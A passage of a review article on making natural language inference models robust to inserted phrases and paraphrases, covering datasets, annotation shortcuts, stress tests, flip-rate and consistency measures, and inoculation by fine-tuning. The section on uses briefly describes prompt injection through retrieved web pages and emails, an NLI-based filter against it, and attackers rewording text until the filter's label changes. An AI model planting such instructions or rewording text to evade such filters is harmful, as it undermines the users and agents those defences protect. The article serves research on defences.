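# Training NLI models on adversarial and paraphrased examples to make them robust to insertions and rewording

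## What NLI models do, and how insertions and paraphrases mislead them

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, conflicts with it, or does neither. Researchers have long treated it as a test of language understanding, and developers now build it into fact-checking software. NLI models score well on standard tests, but many switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when someone adds a few irrelevant words to a sentence or rephrases it. The common remedy is to add such altered sentences to the training data, sometimes in small numbers and sometimes enough to double the dataset.

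### The task and its two main datasets

The text taken as given is the premise, and the text judged against it is the hypothesis. Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, define the three possible labels. Under entailment the hypothesis is necessarily true given the premise, under contradiction it is necessarily false, and under neutral it may be true. Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and three hypotheses:

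- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

"Necessarily" is looser here than in logic. The third hypothesis contradicts the premise only if both sentences describe the same dogs at the same moment. The dog example comes from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which illustrates the problem with two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they refer to the same boat and are neutral if they refer to different boats. The paper's solution was to tie the premise and hypothesis to a single scene. An older version of the task, recognising textual entailment (RTE), has only two labels, entailed and not entailed.

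The dataset they built this way, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 crowd workers read photo captions, without seeing the photos, and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each picked a label, and a label became official if at least three of the five people, including the caption's writer, chose it. Of these pairs, 98% got an official label, but all five people agreed on only 58%. An individual worker's label matched the official one 89% of the time, so some answers counted as model errors are debatable.

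Photo captions are short and concrete. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used much the same method on ten genres of American English, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone calls. Their Multi-Genre NLI corpus, or MultiNLI, has about 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set covers those five, and the "mismatched" set covers the other five to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of text. MultiNLI proved much harder than SNLI. ESIM, one of the best models of the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI and about 72% on MultiNLI.

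### Two ways to build an NLI model

One way is to fine-tune an encoder, a neural network that reads the premise and hypothesis and turns them into vectors, from which a small output layer computes a probability for each label. Developers first train the network on large amounts of ordinary text, then continue the training (fine-tune it) on labelled pairs from SNLI or MultiNLI. The best-known encoders are BERT and its successors RoBERTa and DeBERTa. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) lists their accuracy on MultiNLI as 86.7% for the larger BERT, 90.2% for RoBERTa and 91.1% for the large DeBERTa.

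The other way is to prompt a large language model. Dikaios and colleagues used a prompt that asks whether the premise entails the hypothesis, lists the permitted labels and requests a one-word answer. They then took the label to which the model gave the highest probability. Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters scored between 50.4% (Llama 3.2) and 80.9% (Gemma 2) on MultiNLI, each with the number of worked examples that gave its best score. These models are small, and developers of larger ones now seldom report NLI scores, so these results do not show how the best language models of 2026 compare with encoders. The comparison also favors the encoder, which was trained on nearly 400,000 examples by the same pool of writers as the test examples. Some of what it learned from them has little to do with inference, as the hypothesis-only experiments below show.

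### Where a changed answer matters

Much of the present use of NLI lies in checking text that a language model has generated. The hallucination benchmark *HalluScan* (2026) includes a typical method. A language model splits a response into separate claims. For each claim *c* the program finds the most relevant passage of evidence *e*, and a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on MultiNLI computes the probability that *e* entails *c*. With *N* claims, the hallucination score of the response is

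*s* = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ *P*(entailment | premise = *e*, hypothesis = *c*).

*CLATTER* (2025) has a prompted language model make the same kind of judgement, with instructions on how to reason towards it. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun and Semmar, 2026) describes HallDetect, which also checks claims with a compact encoder but flags the whole response if the encoder predicts with high confidence that the sources contradict even one claim.

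NLI models also filter untrusted content. Web pages and emails that an AI agent retrieves may contain hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) uses off-the-shelf NLI models to compare each retrieved sentence with the user's instruction, and removes sentences that do not fit.

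How much harm a wrong label does depends on how the program uses it. If the program averages over ten claims, one wrong label moves the score by a tenth at most. If it flags the whole response for a single contradiction, a stray phrase that changes one claim's label from entailment to contradiction can get an entirely correct response flagged. The danger is greater still in a filter, because the attacker writes the text and can keep rewording it until the label changes.

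### Shortcuts in the training data

An irrelevant phrase can change a model's answer because models learn shortcuts, which are surface cues that predict the label in the training data but aren't the reason for it. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak and colleagues (2018) trained a model on hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the model should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which gives about 34% on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI, but it scored 69% on SNLI and 55% on MultiNLI.

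To find the give-aways, Poliak and colleagues computed, for each word *w* and label *l*, the share of hypotheses containing the word that carry the label:

*p*(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*).

In the SNLI hypotheses they counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 88% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions. Their explanation is that photo captions mostly describe activities, and the quickest way to contradict one is to say that the person is sleeping.

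Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found the same habits with a simpler classifier. Negation words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" are associated with contradiction, and added purposes and reasons with neutral. Generic words such as "animal" and "instrument" are associated with entailment, because workers wrote true sentences by making a detail of the premise less specific. The example about the dogs in the instructions that every SNLI worker read contains "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick", and probably taught the workers some of these tricks.

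Word overlap between the premise and hypothesis is another shortcut. Some workers wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model therefore gains accuracy by treating shared words as a sign of entailment, but this leads to errors when the hypothesis shares words with the premise and isn't entailed by it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) tests for this with new pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

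To measure how much models depended on such cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and items it got wrong ("hard"). The strongest of three full NLI models scored 87.6% on the easy part of matched MultiNLI and 64.1% on the hard part. Some of this 23.5-point gap may arise because the hard items are difficult for other reasons. Deleting the easy items from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because it can create new cues. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in entailed and neutral pairs, so it becomes a cue against contradiction.

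The problem has persisted since the models of 2018. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) examines NLI datasets written by language models instead of crowd workers. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's evaluation items and 88% on items written by GPT-4, so the machine-written data contained much the same cues to the label, and more of them. *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) finds that NLI models trained on the standard datasets, including DeBERTa-v3, still learn patterns specific to those datasets and predict contradiction too often.

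### The stress tests of 2018

If a model relies on shared words and negation, adding words that change these cues but not the meaning may mislead it. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) tested this systematically in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They first read 100 errors that a leading model had made on matched MultiNLI, and traced 29% to word overlap and 13% to negation words. They then built challenge sets, which are test sets that each expose one weakness.

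The construction rests on a rule of propositional logic: "*p* and True" is equivalent to *p*. Joining a statement that is true in all circumstances to either sentence therefore cannot change the correct label. In the terms used for such edits, it is a label-preserving perturbation. Naik and colleagues applied three versions to every example in the MultiNLI development set. With the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", and a hypothesis that the country's history has been turbulent, they work like this:

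| Test | Words added | Where | Cue disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" | end of hypothesis | lowers the share of common words |
| Negation | "and false is not true" | end of hypothesis | adds a strong negation word |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true", five times | end of premise | makes the premise long and unwieldy |

The suite also covers antonyms, numerical reasoning and spelling errors.

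Sentences like this are unnatural and might confuse people too, so the researchers had three annotators label a sample. Their answers matched the official label 91% of the time on the word overlap test and 85% on the length mismatch test, close to the usual rate of agreement on MultiNLI.

The six models they tested date from the years before BERT. Five are built on BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence in both directions, and the sixth just adds up word vectors. Accuracy on the matched genres, in per cent, fell as follows:

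| Model | Original | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| Stacked BiLSTM with gated attention | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 |
| BiLSTM with attention and mean pooling | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 |
| InferSent (BiLSTM with max pooling) | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 |
| Plain BiLSTM | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| Sum of word vectors | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 |

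Random guessing gives 33% accuracy. On average, accuracy fell by about 23 points on the negation test and about 17 on each of the other two. The model with the best original score had the largest drop on all three.

Naik and colleagues found that the negation phrase led models to give more false "neutral" answers. It did not increase "contradiction" answers, as it would have if "not" had triggered the negation shortcut. False neutrals also rose on the word overlap test, from 35% to 86% of InferSent's errors. The researchers suggest that the extra words dilute the overlap between the sentences, and that models fall back on "neutral" without that overlap. This fits most of the six models well, but it fits the stacked BiLSTM less well, since its share of false neutrals rose only from 33% to 43%. Dilution also may not be the full explanation, because the negation phrase lowered accuracy by 3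 to 10 points more than "and true is true" did, though it is only one word longer.

### Insertions and paraphrases today

Current models are more robust, but adding a single meaningless word still lowers their accuracy. Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, appended one slang expression of emphasis, such as "deadass", "no cap" or "tbh", to each hypothesis. On SNLI, the accuracy of RoBERTa-large fell from 93.1% to 89.8%, and that of ELECTRA-small, a much smaller encoder, fell from 89.1% to 80.2%. GPT-4o-mini, prompted without examples, fell from 87.9% to 86.3%. In one case, the premise describes two young boys from opposing teams playing football, and ELECTRA labeled the hypothesis "boys play football deadass" a contradiction. Insertions often caused this error here, unlike in 2018, so the wrong label that an insertion produces varies with the model and the words inserted.

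The other kind of perturbation is a paraphrase, such as changing "There are animals outdoors" to "Some creatures are out in the open air". A premise about two dogs running in a field entails both sentences, so the label should stay the same. But the paraphrase removes "animals" and "outdoors", which the training data tie to entailment, and a model that relied on those words can no longer use them. Someone also has to check that a paraphrase preserves the label, because no rule of logic guarantees it, as one does for the insertion "and true is true".

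In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) made an even gentler change by replacing a word shared by the premise and hypothesis with the same new word in both. This alters the topic slightly but keeps the reasoning, syntax and word overlap. Fine-tuned encoders and two prompted language models did nearly as well on individual variants as on the originals, but their scores dropped markedly when an item counted as correct only if the model also got most or all of its variants right.

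For newer language models, the type of rewording matters a lot. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests several commercial models on questions whose answer is "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original and a passive-voice version correctly in 98.7% of cases. It did so in only 72.4% of cases when the rewrite turned a statement such as "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into the logically equivalent "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, reached 98.6% on the same rewrites. Simple rewording therefore does little harm to such models. The compact encoders inside many fact-checkers and filters are more vulnerable to it, and they are also the cheapest for a developer to retrain.

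The first question about retraining is whether training on inserted phrases and paraphrases reduces the errors they cause without harming accuracy on ordinary examples. The second is whether a model that has learned to ignore "and true is true" also ignores phrases that were not in its training data, or handles paraphrases better.

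## How inconsistency is measured

To judge whether retraining has made a model more robust, researchers need to know how often its answer changes when the correct answer does not. The stress tests of 2018 compared accuracy before and after an insertion, which works well if nearly all the changes are from right to wrong. Paraphrases change some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so accuracy can stay almost the same even when many answers change.

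### Flip rate and accuracy

A model might label 1,000 pairs as entailed or not entailed and get 850 right. On paraphrases of the same pairs, it gets 45 of those 850 wrong but 40 of the other 150 right. Its accuracy falls only from 85.0% to 84.5%, even though 85 answers have changed. The flip rate, the share of examples whose predicted label changes after a label-preserving perturbation, is 8.5%.

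If *a* answers go from right to wrong and *b* go from wrong to right, out of *N* examples, then with two labels

change in accuracy = (*b* − *a*) / *N*

flip rate = (*a* + *b*) / *N*.

With three labels, the flip rate can be even higher, because a model can switch from one wrong label to another. If the right answer is "entailment", a change from "neutral" to "contradiction" counts as a flip but doesn't affect accuracy.

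Changes do cancel like this in practice. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rephrasing the answer options in a set of multiple-choice science questions turned 149 of a small language model's right answers wrong and 102 of its wrong answers right. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points, although about a tenth of the answers had changed.

A low flip rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it, because a model can be consistent without being good. A model that answers "neutral" to everything never flips, and on a dataset with equal numbers of the three labels it is right a third of the time. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a milder form of this among language models answering paraphrased benchmark questions. Several were highly consistent, but often at the expense of accuracy.

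### Flip rates on checked paraphrases

In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) measured flip rates on the older two-label task, RTE. They built their test set, PaRTE, from 2,400 test pairs from three early RTE competitions. A paraphrasing model rewrote each premise and each hypothesis three times. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that shared too many words with the original, which left 2,449 of 14,400, and then kept the 1,350 that crowd workers judged grammatical and similar in meaning. Choosing the best paraphrase of each sentence gave them 1,178 reworded pairs.

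They then checked these pairs by hand, because two sentences can mean much the same and still support different conclusions. In one of their examples, the paraphrase turns "is expected to top $150 million" into "will top $150 million". The label stays the same because the hypothesis says only that the money will probably be spent, but it could change if the hypothesis were about what is certain. In 52 pairs (4%), the rewording had changed the correct label, even though crowd workers had accepted the new sentences. The researchers removed these pairs and kept 1,126. If they had kept all the pairs, a model that answered those 52 correctly would have had a flip rate up to 4 points higher, because its answers would have changed with the labels.

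The models other than GPT-3 learned the task from MultiNLI, and the researchers counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed". GPT-3 got a prompt and no examples. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrased | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 54.0 | 54.7 | 15.3 |
| BiLSTM | 51.6 | 51.2 | 16.7 |
| BERT | 72.1 | 72.6 | 9.5 |
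| RoBERTa | 83.8 | 82.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 10.1 |

BERT's accuracy rose slightly, although 107 of its answers changed. The two simplest models were barely more accurate than guessing, so their high flip rates may come from being poor at the task overall. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a lower flip rate, though, since GPT-3 was much more accurate than BERT but flipped slightly more often.

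The models changed their predictions more often when the paraphrase reworded both sentences instead of one. For BERT and RoBERTa, the difference was about 5 percentage points. That is only about six pairs, because just 122 pairs had both sentences reworded, but all five models showed an increase.

RoBERTa changed 5.5% of the answers it had originally got right and 20.9% of those it had got wrong. Models presumably have lower confidence in their wrong answers, so a small change in wording is enough to flip them. A study that looks only at originally correct answers will therefore find fewer flips than one that looks at all answers.

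### Several paraphrases per example

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, do restrict themselves to originally correct answers, but they give the model five chances to flip on each. For every hypothesis *h* that a model *M* labels correctly under its premise *p*, a language model called Flan-T5 writes five paraphrases, *h*₁ to *h*₅. The example counts as a failure if

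*M*(*p*, *h*ⱼ) ≠ *M*(*p*, *h*) for at least one *j* from 1 to 5.

The relaxed fooling rate is the share of correctly answered examples that fail in this way. The strict fooling rate counts only changes to the opposite label, from entailment to contradiction or the reverse. "Neutral" has no opposite, so for neutral examples any change counts under both measures.

The researchers tested six models trained on MultiNLI, all versions of BART, RoBERTa or DeBERTa. The relaxed rate averaged 12.9% on MultiNLI and 23.7% on data from other sources. Those sources were SNLI, with a rate of 16.5%, and the three parts of Adversarial NLI (ANLI), with rates between 41% and 49%. ANLI consists of examples that people wrote to make a model fail. The models initially got only 27% to 53% of it right, so many of the correct answers that later changed were probably lucky guesses, which makes the ANLI rates harder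 to interpret.

Arakelyan and colleagues also conclude that about half of the changed labels moved to the opposite one. Their results for each label on MultiNLI, averaged over the six models, give a different impression:

| Correct label | Relaxed fooling rate | Strict fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 13.4% | 2.8% |
| Neutral | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Contradiction | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| All | 12.9% | 6.6% |

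Most of the strict rate comes from neutral examples, which count in full by definition. Of the entailed examples that failed, only about a fifth had a paraphrase that the model labeled a contradiction. For the fact-checkers described earlier that flag a response on a single contradiction, most of the changes would therefore be to "neutral", which doesn't trigger a flag.

The 12.9% is not comparable with PaRTE's 8% for RoBERTa, because a model with five chances to fail will fail more often than a model with one. If each paraphrase flips the answer with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flip in *k* attempts is

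1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If flips were independent, a flip rate of 2.7% per paraphrase would give a relaxed rate of 12.9% with five paraphrases, and a flip rate of 8% would give 34%. Real flips are not independent, since an example that fails on one wording is more likely to fail on another. A relaxed rate of 12.9% therefore implies only that the average flip rate is between 2.6%, if one of the five paraphrases flips in each inconsistent example, and 12.9%, if all five do.

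The choice of measure may matter less for ranking models. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about medical images, compared the share of questions where at least one paraphrase changed the answer with the share of all paraphrase pairs that got different answers. On 500 questions, the two measures had a correlation of 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order.

### Who decides that a paraphrase is equivalent

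Flan-T5 sometimes changes the meaning of a sentence when paraphrasing it, so Arakelyan and colleagues filter the paraphrases with the model under test. They keep a paraphrase only if that model labels the original hypothesis as entailing the new one and the new one as entailing the original.

It is reasonable to filter paraphrases by whether the model itself labels them equivalent to the original hypotheses. A model that labels two sentences equivalent but gives them different labels under the same premise is inconsistent, even if a person would not call the sentences equivalent. The filter also takes very few resources to run. But the model may be wrong about the equivalence, in which case the different labels could be correct. To check, two people compared 100 original hypotheses with their paraphrases and judged 99 of the pairs equivalent.

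Even an error rate of 1% per paraphrase can affect up to 5% of examples, because each example has five paraphrases, and the faulty ones are the most likely to change a label. The two people also compared the hypotheses with each other and not with the premise, and Verma and colleagues found that sentences that pass such a comparison can still change the label of the pair. Errors on this scale could account for part of the 12.9%, though not most of it. Each model also ends up with its own set of paraphrases, so a gap of less than a point, such as the one between the large DeBERTa (11.5%) and BART (12.4%), is weak evidence of which model is more robust.

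The filter may also remove paraphrases that it should keep. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, tried NLI models for the same job and found them too strict, because people rephrase freely. In a scene at a grocery checkout, for example, "The man got a discount" can become "The man saved 10% with a coupon". The second sentence adds a detail, so the two aren't equivalent, but it supports the same conclusion about whether the man is smiling. Srikanth and colleagues accept such paraphrases if the label stays the same and the new sentence fits the situation. They collected 7,782 for 1,000 problems from crowd workers, and one of the researchers checked each paraphrase.

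They also had language models paraphrase the same problems. On three of their four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine-written paraphrases than on the human ones, which differed more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure. Tests that rely on a paraphrasing model, such as PaRTE and the fooling rates, may therefore overstate how robust models are to human paraphrases.

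### Separating wording from other causes of error

A model can get a problem wrong because it can't solve the problem or because the wording misled it. Srikanth and colleagues designed a measure to tell these apart. Their paraphrastic consistency, *P*c, is the probability that a model's answers to two phrasings of the same problem are both right or both wrong. Let θ be the share of a problem's phrasings that the model answers correctly. Two phrasings picked at random are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)², so, averaging over all problems,

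*P*c = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)].

Two models can both be 80% accurate on problems with five phrasings each but differ in *P*c. Suppose the first gets every phrasing right on 80% of the problems and every phrasing wrong on the rest. Its *P*c is 1, and none of its errors are due to wording. If the second gets four of the five phrasings right on every problem, its *P*c is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the lowest value possible at that accuracy. All its errors are due to wording, because it can solve each problem when it is phrased differently. With two labels, 1 − *P*c is the rate at which the prediction flips between two random phrasings.

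Real models fall in between, and the same quantities show where. If *A* is the overall accuracy, the variance of a right-or-wrong score is *A*(1 − *A*). The part of this that arises between phrasings of the same problem is E[θ(1 − θ)], so the share of the variance due to wording is

E[θ(1 − θ)] / *A*(1 − *A*).

The experiments used two tasks related to NLI. In defeasible NLI, the model decides whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. If the hypothesis is that a woman is bowling a strike, a sentence saying that her ball went into the gutter makes it less likely. In abductive NLI, the model picks the more plausible of two explanations for how a story got from its beginning to its end. On the defeasible problems that come from SNLI, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 84.6% and a *P*c of 90.1%, after a correction for how the researchers had picked the problems. By the formula, wording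 then accounts for about 38% of the variance, and for between 37% and 45% on the other three datasets.

Like the flip rate, *P*c can make a model look good for giving the same answer to everything. In the abductive task, two simple models scored 100% on consistency with an accuracy of about 52%, as a model would if it always picked the same option. RoBERTa models trained on 5% or less of the defeasible data gave one answer to everything and were highly consistent. With more data they became more accurate but less consistent, because they had begun to distinguish between examples and rewording could now change their answers. A fall in consistency during training is therefore not always a bad sign.

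Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether shortcuts explain the inconsistency. They trained a model on the new sentence alone, like the hypothesis-only models described earlier, and used it to separate problems that probably contain a give-away from those that probably don't. If shortcuts were the whole cause, RoBERTa should have been consistent on the problems without a give-away. Its *P*c on those was 84.0%, 86.5% and 93.5% on the three defeasible datasets, compared with 91.4%, 87.4% and 90.9% on the problems with one. Removing give-away words from the training data would probably not be enough to make a model robust to paraphrase.

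### Differences between training runs

The measurements so far compare one trained model's outputs on two versions of a text. A study of robustness training also compares two models, one trained with the extra examples and one without, and these would differ somewhat even if the extra examples had no effect. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured this variation by fine-tuning BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the output layer.

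Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples varied little across the 100 models, from 83.6% to 84.8%, but individual answers varied more. All the models were right on 66% of the examples and all were wrong on 5%. On the rest, more than a quarter of the examples, at least one model was right and at least one was wrong. Two models picked at random gave different labels to 6.9% of the examples on average. That is close to the flip rates for BERT and RoBERTa in PaRTE, even though the text here had not been reworded. If a developer retrains BERT on paraphrases and 7% of its answers to ordinary examples change, normal variation between training runs may account for all of the change.

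The runs diverged far more on challenge sets. McCoy and colleagues used the test from *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, which includes pairs that swap subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. If a single retrained model scores 30 points higher than a single original model on such a test, it may have had a luckier start, so a convincing comparison needs several runs of each.

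### Contradictions between related pairs

A model can also contradict itself on sentences that differ in meaning but have a logical connection. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, split each hypothesis into "atoms", which are the separate facts it states. In one example the premise describes a father and daughter on a lawn mower, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". Its atoms include "There are two people", which the premise entails, and "There are two people who are men", which it contradicts. The labels have to fit together as follows:

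- If the premise entails the hypothesis, it must entail every atom.
- If it contradicts the hypothesis, it must contradict at least one atom.
- If the hypothesis is neutral, at least one atom must be neutral and none may be a contradiction.

Six language models, all from 2024 or earlier, labeled 1,000 SNLI pairs and their atoms. An atom counted only if the same model had agreed that the hypothesis entails it. In per cent:

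| Model | Accuracy | Consistent, all pairs | Consistent when the label was right | Consistent when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 87.9 | 89.6 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2 | 81.2 | 88.2 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2 | 80.9 | 85.9 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 46.9 |

Even when GPT-4o had the right label, its answers about the atoms conflicted with that label a tenth of the time. Some of these conflicts may come from the atoms themselves, which can be very awkward sentences ("The thing the person is trying to do is finish"). A hypothesis with six atoms also gives a model six chances to make a mistake. These two factors explain the gap between the last two columns less easily. Contradictory answers about the atoms are a fairly good sign that the main label is wrong,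 and they can be spotted without knowing the correct label.

Wu and Last (2025), in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, likewise use only a model's own labels. They replace one word of a hypothesis *H* with its antonym to get a new sentence *H*′, then have the model label three pairs: premise and *H*, *H* and *H*′, and premise and *H*′. The first two labels limit what the third can be. In one example, the premise is that regulation remains possible in the future. A model labeled the premise as entailing "Regulation is a possibility for the future", and labeled that sentence as contradicting "Regulation is a possibility for the past". The consistent label for the premise and the "past" sentence was therefore "contradiction", but the model labeled them "entailment".

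They tested four fine-tuned models (BART, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and the more recent ModernBERT) and no prompted ones. On MultiNLI, the models broke the four rules at these rates:

| Premise and *H* | *H* and *H*′ | Inconsistent answer for premise and *H*′ | Share inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | anything but entailment | 6–10% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | anything but contradiction | 26–35% |
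| Neutral | Entailment | contradiction | 2–5% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | entailment | 1–2% |

The last two rules are easier to obey, since they rule out one label each and leave the model two.

*Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports far fewer violations of the second rule. Its RoBERTa-based model, trained mainly on SNLI, followed the rule in 98.3% of cases, whereas Wu and Last's models broke it in 15% to 29% of cases on SNLI sentences. One reason is that Blanck and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had labeled the first two pairs correctly. Another is probably that a language model wrote the new sentences to be entailments, neutral sentences or contradictions, and the NLI model tended to give such a sentence the same label when it appeared with a different premise. A model using a hypothesis-only shortcut behaves this way. If it calls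 every sentence about sleeping a contradiction, it will follow the rule very well, so shortcuts can produce high consistency. Swapping a single word for its antonym leaves fewer such cues, though it also produces some odd sentences, such as one about "the nonhuman body".

Researchers also have to be sure that a rule is valid before they count violations of it. Some earlier studies assumed that if *a* contradicts *b*, then *b* contradicts *a*, but Blanck and colleagues argue that this rule does not quite fit the data. Their model followed it in only 79.5% of cases. SNLI premises are captions of real photos, so they always describe something possible, but a false hypothesis may describe something impossible. When such a hypothesis becomes the premise, the usual labels no longer apply in the same way. In their view, a weaker rule does hold, namely that if *a* contradicts *b*, then *b* does not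 entail *a*. The model followed this rule in 99.6% of cases. Wording also matters. In half of the 50 exceptions they read, swapping the sentences had put "the man" before "a man", which makes it unclear whether both refer to the same person.

### Newer language models

Few NLI flip rates are available for the large language models of 2025 and 2026. Developers rarely use NLI to evaluate these models, as Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues note in *Lost in Inference*. The closest substitutes are tests of logic and general knowledge.

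Gu and Chen, whose results on individual rewrites appeared above, also scored models on whole "families" of questions. A family has an original question and four rewrites, and it counts as consistent only if the model gets all five right. In per cent:

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Families entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 |
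| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 |

Scoring five answers together lowers any result. If the rewrites were no harder than the originals and errors were independent, an accuracy of 98.9% would give about 95% of families entirely right. GPT-5.4-mini got only 60.3% of families entirely right, so the rewrites must be harder for it, mostly those that add or move negations.

GPT-5.4-mini scored higher with more reasoning, reaching 85.4% at the highest setting. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% because a gain on some families offset a loss on others. It rose from 50% to 94% on families with stacked negations but fell from 92% to 20% on families about "all" and "some". On the "all" and "some" families, it answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions and was wrong each time. This error is equivalent to a false "neutral" in NLI.

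*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 language models outside logic, on factual and mathematical questions, and found substantial inconsistency between paraphrases, even with random sampling switched off. Models often failed a question in one wording but could answer it in another, which is the pattern *P*c is meant to detect.

The strongest models do much better on formal problems. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6% of syllogisms correctly and gave consistent answers across all four variants for 99.0% of them. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was correct on 88.9% and consistent on 71.9%. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested models on sets of rules in which the right conclusion depends on how one reads "not". Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. A model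 that answers every version correctly is also consistent, so tests like these find little or no inconsistency in the best models.

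## Inoculation with a small number of challenge examples

The least demanding form of robustness training is to train a finished NLI model a little more, sometimes on only 100 examples of the kind it gets wrong. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) introduced the method and named it after vaccination, likening the challenge examples to a small dose of a pathogen. The method is unrelated to the one in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), in which developers instruct a language model to show an unwanted trait during training so that it shows less of the trait later, without the instruction.

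Liu and colleagues wanted to know why models fail challenge sets, which a low score alone doesn't show. One possible reason is that the training data contain nothing like the challenge examples, in which case a few such examples should be enough to fix the problem. Another is that this type of model can't learn what the test requires, and then extra examples won't help much.

### The procedure

1. Train a model on the original data, here MultiNLI.
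2. Measure its accuracy on the original test set and on the challenge test set. The difference is the performance gap.
3. Continue training the model on a small sample of challenge examples that are not in the challenge test set.
4. Stop when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes through the sample.
5. Measure accuracy on both test sets again.

Liu and colleagues repeated steps 3 to 5 with larger and larger samples, up to 1,000 examples. Each sample contained all the smaller ones. They used the original development set to decide when to stop, both to avoid using extra challenge data and to check that the model had not completely forgotten the original task.

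Suppose a model scores 80% on the original test and 55% on the challenge test, so that the gap is 25 points. After fine-tuning on 100 challenge examples it scores 79% and 78%. The share of the gap that has closed is

(challenge accuracy after − challenge accuracy before) / gap = (78 − 55) / 25 = 92%.

The gap in this formula is always the gap before inoculation. If the model had instead scored 65% on both tests after inoculation, the two scores would be equal, but only 40% of the original gap would count as closed, and the model would have lost 15 points on ordinary examples.

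Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- **The gap closes and the original score holds.** The model was able to learn what the test requires, so the original training data probably lacked variety.
- **Neither score changes.** The model can't adapt even after seeing examples, which suggests a weakness in this type of model.
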